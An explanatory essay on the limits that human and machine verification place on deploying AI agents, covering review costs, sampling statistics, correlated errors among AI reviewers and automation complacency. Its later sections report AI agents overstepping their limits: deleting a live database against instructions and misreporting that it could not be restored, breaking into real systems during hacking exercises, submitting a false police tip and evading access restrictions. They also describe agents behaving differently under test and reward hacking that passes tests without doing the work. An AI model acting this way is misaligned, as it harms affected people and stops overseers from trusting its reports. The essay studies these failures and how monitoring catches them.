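The same complaint comes from accounting, where *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026) describes checking as using up some of the time AI saves. The size of the problem probably varies a great deal within the profession. An accountant can check in a moment whether a total matches the bank statement, but deciding whether an unusual expense is deductible may mean reading the contract behind it.

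Sometimes the person who uses AI skips the check and a colleague has to do it. "Workslop" is AI-generated content that looks good but lacks the substance to be useful. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40% of US workers had received some from colleagues in the past month. Each case took almost two hours to deal with, and the survey team estimated the loss at $9 million a year for a firm with 10,000 employees.

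That comes to $900 per employee. If the average employee costs the firm $90,000 a year, workslop costs it about 1% of its payroll. A loss of this size is worth preventing, but it is unlikely to decide whether a firm uses AI. The estimate depends on workers' memories and on what they count as workslop, and it doesn't subtract the time AI saved elsewhere.

Workslop does show why people who use AI may overestimate its benefits. *AI Debt* compares unchecked AI output to a loan that one person takes out and another often has to repay. The paper reviews evidence from legal practice, education, academic publishing and other fields, and recommends measuring time over the whole workflow instead of asking individual users how much they saved. If a lawyer saves an hour on a brief and a colleague spends two hours checking which citations are real, the lawyer will honestly report a gain even though the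 two of them have lost an hour overall.

Checking takes mental effort as well as time. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes this broader "verification burden" in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026). Deciding when to stop checking is usually harder than deciding when to stop writing, because a checker doesn't know whether any errors remain. Finding an error starts another round of correcting and checking, and research that Feigh cites found that people are less likely to fix a mistake if the fix takes more work. Checking can also be discouraging, because an hour of careful work may turn up no errors.

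Feigh connects this burden to accountability using an idea the cognitive engineer David Woods described in 1985, that automation can take over the practical decisions while a person remains responsible for the outcome. For example, a loan officer may have to sign 60 AI-written assessments a day without time to question any of them. Hiring more people into the same position would help only if they had the time, training and authority to reject the AI's work.

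Feigh says that these studies don't establish a universal "tax" on AI use. One of her main examples, METR's trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI, tested tools from early 2025. The evidence is more consistent about the direction of change than about its size. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) cites research inside firms which found that intensive use of AI shifts work towards supervising and evaluating its output, and Feigh cites a survey in which knowledge workers described a similar shift.

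### Would better models solve the problem?

People have to check AI's work so closely because models still make mistakes. Yu and colleagues list accuracy among three factors that determine how fast firms adopt AI. A firm can pay to build a more accurate model for its own tasks, which is usually too expensive, or wait until general-purpose models are good enough. Yu and colleagues cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that even leading models do worse than the average worker on most tasks. On this account, a firm that waits for a better model may be making a sensible choice.

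GPT-5.5 looks more capable on OpenAI's GDPval test, where it scored about 85%. But a business process often involves several tasks in a row. If a model does each of five steps acceptably 85% of the time and its failures are independent, it completes the whole process only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). At 98% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time. Model quality can therefore limit automation even when the model does well on each task, and in such cases better models would allow far more of it.

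The strongest evidence for the capability account comes from comparing models on the same test. In the GDPval estimates, using GPT-4o was slower than working by hand, while using GPT-5.5 was more than twice as fast as working by hand, with no change in review time. That improvement didn't require more reviewers or better tests, though review time limits how large it can get.

Better models can also make each check less effective. Feigh compares checking AI to airport security screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. Suppose a model makes errors in 20 of 100 drafts and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so four get through. A better model makes only five errors, but the reviewer has come to expect clean drafts and catches just half, so two or three get through. That is still an improvement, and the better model would let more errors through only if the reviewer's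 catch rate fell below 20%.

A firm also has to find out that a model is reliable before it can safely check less. Suppose it checks n randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were e, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − e)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the firm needs this chance to be at most 5% when e is 0.01, which takes about 300 checks, or 150 hours at half an hour per check. For an error rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 checks, or 1,500 hours, which is most of one person's working year.

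A firm that uses agents to draft marketing emails can settle for the lower standard or skip the exercise, but one that uses them to pay invoices may need the higher standard. If that firm switches to a new model every few months, it must repeat much of the work. Other firms' results and public benchmarks can help, but only if the tasks are similar. So a better model fully relaxes the limit only after somebody has checked it enough to know how much better it is.

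Some firms may be waiting to see how agents work out at other firms. Yu and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which it is best to adopt a risky new technology gradually. As years pass without a disaster, a future one seems less likely and the technology spreads to more industries. A hospital that is waiting for such evidence might not start any sooner if it had twice as many reviewers. A more capable AI model might not persuade it either, since in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adoption should be slower when the technology has a higher growth rate and setbacks could do great damage.

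### How to tell the two explanations apart

Researchers could compare tasks that a model does equally well but that take different amounts of time to check. Suppose a model's supplier letters and tax opinions are both acceptable 90% of the time, but a letter takes two minutes to check and an opinion takes two hours. If model quality limits delegation, firms should be about as willing to delegate one as the other, but if checking is the limit, they should delegate far more of the letters. Researchers could also test whether model quality is the limit by comparing tasks that are equally quick to check but that the model does with different success rates.

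Some of the necessary data may already exist. GDPval covers 44 occupations and includes graders' review times. *How Organizations Use AI* measures which groups of workers use ChatGPT, how intensively, and for which tasks. Combining such data could show whether the quality of a model's work or the time needed to check it better predicts how much people use the model. Models tend to be best at the tasks that are easiest to check, so researchers would need a large sample to find enough exceptions. They would also have to account for the harm a mistake would do, since firms may be slow to delegate work such as tax opinions for that reason alone.

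The release of a new model offers another test because it reaches many firms at almost the same time. If capability was the limit, firms should start giving AI more work within weeks, including firms whose reviewers were already busy. If verification was the limit, most of the growth should occur in firms whose reviewers had time to spare. Some growth in the busy firms would fit either explanation, since reviewers have less to correct when a model makes fewer mistakes. Researchers would therefore need to record what share of the output each firm checked before and after the release. Otherwise, they could conclude that a weak model had been a firm's only limit when the firm had actually expanded its use of AI by checking less.

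## Can AI do the checking?

The queueing models and most of the workplace evidence treat people's hours as the limit on verification capacity. If machines can check the work, a firm can buy more capacity the way it buys more agents, and it has less reason to limit deployment to the pace of human checking. How much human checking machines can replace depends on what each kind of check establishes. Machine-checked proof establishes the most, but it suits only a small part of the work firms want agents to do.

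### Machine-checked proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which people or agents write definitions, statements and proofs as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks every logical step and rejects any proof that contains a gap. The check is the same whether a professor or an agent wrote the proof.

In October 2026 Axiom Math formalized in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the problems they found in the published articles were minor, such as errors in tables, but 34 were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem.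 Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and avoided it by taking another route. Nine days later Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

The time this takes is falling quickly. In September, Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2). One researcher and dozens of agents needed 11 days. After Andrew Wiles presented his original proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before one found a critical gap, which Wiles then spent a year trying to repair.

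By November, a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the Lean proof in 28.7 hours (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The new proof was one-seventh as long, and no researcher steered the work. The agents started with 47 smaller results from the September proof and a list of 60 statements to prove, so better models don't account for the whole speedup. But a grading program accepted or rejected each proof without anyone reading it, so verification capacity in this field grows with computing power.

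People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a properly written statement. People would soon notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that is true and easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because its proof would pass Lean's check but establish the wrong thing.

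Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. He thinks the proof's existence is by far the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a faulty list of groups would have made it false. Anthropic could check its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem more easily, because a program confirmed that it matched the one in Mathlib, a library of Lean mathematics that human experts check.

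The label "checked in Lean" can also cover less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Buzzard counts about 290 theorems in them that come with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper addresses Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Lean code is still worth having, since a sign error has already led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which came with it. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers in Lean, includes a notice that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals.

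Reading 5,600 lines instead of 43.1 million saves a lot of time, but it is possible only when somebody can state exactly what a correct result is. The payments company could write the rule "no refund exceeds the original payment" and have agents prove that the code obeys it, but it couldn't do the same for "customers find the receipt clear". Proof saves the most human time when the requirement is much shorter than the work that satisfies it.

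### Tests, and comparison with the old system

A test is far easier to write than a formal specification because it needs only an example or a rule. Osmani argues that tests now take little effort because agents can write them as well as the code. An agent that can run its own tests uses each failure to revise the code, and a person sees the result only once it passes. Without such tests, the person has to find and report each bug, which Osmani considers the slowest and most expensive way to work.

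He particularly emphasizes property tests, which try to break a rule. Useful rules include that decoding an encoded value returns the original, or that retrying a payment has the same effect as making it once. An agent's own test examples tend to follow the same logic as its code, but the testing tool generates inputs the agent didn't choose. When an input breaks the rule, the tool trims it to the smallest input that still does, which makes the cause easier to see.

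More computing power makes it possible to test more inputs. If a fault appears on one input in a million, a thousand random inputs have a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while three million have a 95% chance. But this finds only faults that break a written rule, and only if the generator can produce the inputs that trigger them.

When agents write both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a fictional company whose agents connect online shops to accounting software. The agents copy a published example that wrongly records sales tax as revenue, and they take the expected values for their tests from the same example. Every test passes, and the error spreads to several shops until an accountant notices. Running the same tests more times wouldn't reveal the error, so the company would need expected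 values from an independent source, such as accounting rules.

An older system can be that source. Osmani suggests that anyone replacing a system should run the old and new versions on randomly selected inputs and compare the results, which avoids having to work out the right answers in advance. If the payments company rewrote its receipt code to make it faster, it could run a million past receipts through both versions overnight, and its engineers would need to look only at the receipts for which the results differed.

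A match shows that the new code does what the old code did, mistakes included. If the company is fixing a bug that puts the wrong currency on some receipts, the old code is wrong on exactly those receipts. Each corrected receipt will then differ from the old version, as will any receipt with a new fault, and an engineer has to tell them apart. Comparison is therefore most useful when nothing is supposed to change, and it can't check a new feature.

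### Review by another model

Much agent work has no exact specification or older version to check it against, so firms ask another model to review it, as the company that automated most of its code review did. A model can review almost anything, including a contract or a marketing plan, but it is much harder to know how reliable its approval is.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studies Copilot Reviewer, an AI reviewer that GitHub introduced in February 2025. It reads a pull request, comments on possible bugs and suggests improvements, but a human maintainer still decides whether to merge the code. The study covers about 975,000 pull requests from March 2024 to February 2026 in 3,937 open-source projects written mostly in Python. It compares 689 maintainers who began using the reviewer at different times with maintainers who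 hadn't yet started, including 1,902 who never did.

The reviewer did not reduce the maintainers' workload. After adopting it, they reviewed about 10% more PRs, and each PR had about 14% more review comments. The number of PRs from human accounts jumped in the first month and then fell below the level of the comparison group, while the number from bot accounts rose steadily. Human PRs also became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines, and bot PRs became slightly larger. Contributors may have sent more work because they expected quick feedback. Maintainers who expected more work may also have been more likely to adopt the reviewer.

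The effect on speed differed by account type. At any given moment, a human PR that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to merge than a PR it had not reviewed, while a bot PR it had reviewed was about 21% less likely. The second figure doesn't isolate the effect of Copilot's review, because the comparison group mixes human and bot PRs, and bot PRs may merge more slowly with or without an AI reviewer.

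The result for bots is also weak evidence about AI agents. Most of the bots follow fixed rules, such as updating a component when a new version appears, and only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were agents. People may also have used AI to write PRs that were counted as human. More importantly, Xu and colleagues measured workload and merging speed, not the errors the reviewer caught or missed. A faster merge could mean that Copilot found the faults early, or that its comments reassured a maintainer who then looked less closely.

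### When two checkers miss the same errors

A firm that doesn't fully trust one AI reviewer can add a second. Suppose each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%, since a tenth of a tenth is a hundredth. But two models that learned from similar text may find the same mistakes convincing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

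both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses 10% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, the share of errors that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both, per 1,000 | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed |
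| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 33 | 33% |
| 0.39 | 45 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

Measured correlations fall in the middle of this range. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. The correlation could be higher in practice, since a firm usually has one model judge another's work rather than a fixed list of statements.

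Firms often try to solve this by choosing models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

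By this formula, accuracy can matter more than variety. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 5.5%. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 reduces joint misses to 3.7%, while halving both miss rates reduces them to 2.6%. The gain from accuracy may shrink as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer. But even if the correlation rose to 0.7 as the miss rates halved, joint misses would fall to 3.6%.

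Larger panels disappoint too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

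9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, adding more models would never bring the panel above 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two similar tasks the best member beat the panel. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time. Current models would probably make fewer errors on clearer tasks, since people disagree about many of these sentences and the panel included models as old as GPT-4o.

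In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested newer models on questions with definite answers. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so a firm that compares its checkers only in pairs can underestimate how often all of them fail together. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 could also be mistakes in the answer key, which would look the same in the data as errors shared by every model.

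Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both, they must share an error. But this check misses the errors of a model that is confidently wrong, because accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one is consistent.

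### Checking a sample

People can also check a random sample of the output and infer how reliable the rest is. The rule of three gives a quick estimate: if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 300 clean checks that a firm needs to show an error rate below 1% are one case of it. For a failure rate p, setting the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and taking logarithms gives

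n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. One failure among the n raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The required sample size doesn't depend on how much work the agents do. If 300 checks find no errors, they support the same 1% limit on the error rate whether the agents send 10,000 marketing emails or a million. Output of this kind can therefore grow a hundredfold without more reviewers, which counts against tying agents' pace to reviewers' hours. But a 1% limit allows up to 100 bad emails out of 10,000, and up to 10,000 out of a million. If a firm can tolerate only a fixed number of failures, its sample has to grow in proportion to its output, so reviewers' time limits the pace again.

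Sampling is nearly useless for detecting rare disasters. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records once in every million tasks. A sample of 3,000 tasks would contain no deletions 99.7% of the time, and the firm could conclude only that the deletion rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million requires checking three million tasks and finding no deletions. At half an hour per task, that is 1.5 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work for one person.

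The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every failure they see. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. It assumes, too, that the trials are independent. Zinner describes agents that copied one faulty example into several shops' software. If they had copied it into 40 shops' software, inspecting all 40 would reveal little more about the example than inspecting one.

A more serious problem arises if a system behaves differently when people test it. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 trial payments correctly but can tell trial payments from real ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on its failure rate for trial payments, but not for real ones. The agent could behave differently without being deceptive, since trial data may be tidier than real data.

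A firm can reduce this problem by sampling live work after the agent has finished, so that nothing distinguishes the payments people will check from the rest. By then the money has left the account, which makes this a poor way to control irreversible actions. Sampling also can't reveal a fault triggered by something that hasn't happened yet, such as the end of the tax year or the arrival of an invoice with a malicious instruction hidden in it.

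### False confidence or cheap checks?

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because models share blind spots. Osmani, writing from a software developer's perspective, says that agents make it possible to check work with little effort. These claims mostly concern different checks, so they conflict less than they seem to. An end-to-end test shows whether a payment goes through, regardless of whether the model that wrote the code judged it correct. The warning about shared blind spots applies most directly when one model's judgment replaces a person's.

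The measurements support the warning on that point. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, a firm that assumed their misses were independent would expect 10 of every 1,000 errors to get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 55 would. The second reviewer would still catch 45 of the 100 errors that the first one missed, which is a good return on a few cents of computing. The harm comes if the firm stops using human reviewers because it expects only 10 errors to get through.

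Osmani draws on practical experience and doesn't count the errors that escape, so his case that agents can check most software work is plausible but unproven. He also keeps a person responsible for what the firm releases. That person reviews evidence, such as test results and screenshots, as well as the code. This should shorten each review, which in the queueing model raises the amount of work a team can sustain but doesn't remove the limit.

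A firm can measure how often its AI reviewers miss the same errors by planting known ones, as it might to test its human reviewers. If it planted 200 errors and each of two reviewers missed 10%, about two would get past both if the misses were independent and about 11 if the correlation were 0.5. People would have to prepare a set of errors for each kind of work, but not for each output. The difficult part is making the errors realistic, because people tend to plant the ones they can already imagine.

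## What goes wrong when agents outrun the people checking them?

A firm that deploys agents faster than it can check them risks four kinds of harm. Ordinary mistakes can pile up, agents can take actions nobody can reverse, reviewers can approve work they haven't really looked at, and agents can pass a check without doing what the firm wanted. These harms need different remedies. More reviewers would help clear a pile of mistakes, but they couldn't undo an agent's leak of customer data.

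### Mistakes that pile up

Say the payments company merges 30 unchecked changes a day and 2% of them contain a fault. That adds only 0.6 faults a day, but the number in the live product also depends on how long each one stays there:

undiscovered faults = faults added per day × average days until someone finds one

This is Little's law, which also relates the length of a queue to the wait. If customers take 50 days on average to notice a fault, the product contains about 30 faults at any moment. If better monitoring cuts that time to five days, the number falls to three. Finding faults sooner can therefore partly replace preventing them, as long as the company can repair the damage.

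Accumulated problems can also slow later work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but the gain faded within about two months. Warnings from automated tools that look for possible faults rose by about 30%, code complexity rose by more than 40%, and both increases lasted. Projects where these measures rose went on to add code more slowly.

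However, a warning does not necessarily mean that the code will fail, and the projects chose when to adopt Cursor. The study also covers older tools and doesn't isolate the effect of missing review. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the share of changes that engineers reverted did not rise. Unchecked work therefore plausibly lets problems accumulate, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

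### Which outages did AI cause?

An outage is easier to see than a slow decline in code quality, but its cause can be hard to establish from outside. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system two months earlier. The newspaper said the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon confirmed an interruption to a cost-tracking tool in part of China, but blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions. The two accounts can both be true, and Amazon's later requirement that a second person review access to live systems makes sense under either.

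A report the following month shows how easily the evidence can be exaggerated. The Financial Times described an internal Amazon note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a series of outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal document.

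Nobody has shown that AI caused the cluster of outages in November 2026 that affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026) presents an expert's view that firms are breaking their systems by replacing experienced developers with AI-written code. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) blames decades of neglected maintenance and underinvestment. Either explanation could be true of the industry in general without accounting for any particular outage.

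*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The government's statement does not rule out that faulty AI-written code was involved in some of them, although Microsoft said that its own outage did not stem from AI.

The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to hurried patching of software flaws that AI had found. The flaws were real, and the agency's staff had to fix them before attackers could use them. Former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). But waiting to test each patch leaves the flaw open in the meantime.

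### Actions that nobody can take back

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones. That kind of safeguard protects the data even when no reviewer is watching, so it reduces how much checking a firm needs.

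Restoring a backup can't undo everything an agent does. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

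In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name. It downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI can remove a malicious package and a firm can replace a leaked password, but neither removes the copies an intruder has already made.

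Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work with no human input between steps, so a person who read the record at the end would have been too late to intervene. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since deployed an automated monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the behaviour in these incidents, they caught it reliably. That is encouraging, but it is harder to build monitors for kinds of incident that haven't happened yet.

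The conditions were unusual, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

### Detection delay as a measure of capacity

A milder incident took longer to become known. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the site contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit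 submitting forms.

Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The harm was therefore small, though largely by chance. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

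Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other actions. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

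A delay like this is a useful measure of verification capacity because it shows how long a bad action goes unnoticed in practice, whereas a count of reviewers or monitors shows only how much checking a firm attempts. The 81 days are an upper limit on the detection delay, because they also include any time Anthropic spent investigating the tip and deciding whom to tell.

One of the hacking incidents went unnoticed for longer: it took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. The company had already searched about 141,000 records of model activity, but that search missed a set of exercises that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap while gathering records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person working full time at one minute per record would have needed more than 70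 years to review them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A firm can calculate the delay only for incidents it eventually finds, so a firm that finds obvious problems within a day and never finds the subtle ones will appear to have excellent monitoring. The firm could correct for this by having an agent take harmless but forbidden actions at random times, then recording how long each alert takes to arrive and how many never do.

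### How often does agents' work fail?

Incident reports don't show how often agents fail, and the available failure rates vary greatly with the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The test was a hacking exercise. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

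At the other extreme, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitors found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. At a million outputs a day, that could still mean up to 100 daily cases. The rate also includes only cases the monitors noticed. Neither figure is a good estimate for an agent that answers customers or fixes receipts.

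There is even less evidence on whether checked deployments fail less often than unchecked ones. Companies seldom publish failures, and they tend to check their riskiest work most closely. A hospital may check every AI-drafted prescription and none of its AI-written newsletters, and still find more serious errors in the prescriptions. Simply comparing the two would make checking look harmful. A fairer test would be to check a random half of one kind of low-risk work before release, then audit both halves equally carefully afterward.

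### Approval without inspection

A firm may have a person approve every action and still have little real oversight. Busy reviewers skip checks partly because each one delays other work, but psychologists have found that people also monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the standard review, uses "automation complacency" for inadequate monitoring of a machine, which occurs mainly when other tasks compete for attention. "Automation bias" means following a machine's advice instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Both affect experts as well as novices. Practice doesn't remove complacency, and training and instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias.

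The best-known complacency experiment is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. Participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the missed faults. It therefore seems unwise to have people review a consistently good agent between other duties. A firm might catch more errors by setting aside an hour for review than by spreading the same hour over a day.

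In a similar simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students an automated aid that warned of most events but not all. These students responded to 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. Students also followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges in front of them showed the instructions were wrong.

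Experiments in medicine have found similar effects with AI output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
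| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the scans right when the AI was wrong. The radiologists didn't rate scans without AI suggestions, so the gaps combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

A randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) isolates the harm better. They gave 44 doctors, all trained to use AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Both trials used artificial error rates, so they show that wrong advice misleads professionals but not how often this happens at work.

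A health insurance case shows how little people may check what they approve, though it involved simple software rather than an AI agent. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a program at the insurer Cigna flagged claims whose tests didn't match the listed diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months, they rejected more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours. Cigna disputed the article's portrayal of the process.

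Such approval can be worse than openly having no check, because a manager who sees a signature on every decision has no obvious reason to restrict what the agent can do, as they might if they knew nobody reviewed its work. Planting known errors in that work would expose the problem. It might also make reviewers more attentive, since participants in the 1993 experiment watched more closely when the automation was less predictable. But they were monitoring gauges, and the result may not apply to reviewing documents.

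### Does relying on AI weaken the ability to check it?

A firm's verification capacity can also fall while its number of reviewers stays the same. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI, but the study wasn't randomized, and changes in workload or patients could also explain some of the decline.

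Aviation offers evidence on which skills fade. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. A reviewer's work is more like these mental tasks than like moving the controls. Pilots seemed to keep these skills better if they stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew.

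People who start out with AI may never learn to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools and gave a random half an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code, so how a firm has junior staff use AI may matter more than whether they use it.

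None of these experiments followed people whose main job is to review agents. Constant reviewing might preserve or even improve the relevant skill. But a reviewer who learns only from AI-written drafts may find it harder to notice omissions common to all of them.

### Work that passes the check but misses the intention

Developers train many coding models by rewarding them when their code passes automated tests. A model can earn the reward by solving the problem or by making the program exit with a "success" signal before any test has run. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking. A firm that uses such a model can't treat a passed test as independent evidence that the code works, because the model learned to pass tests.

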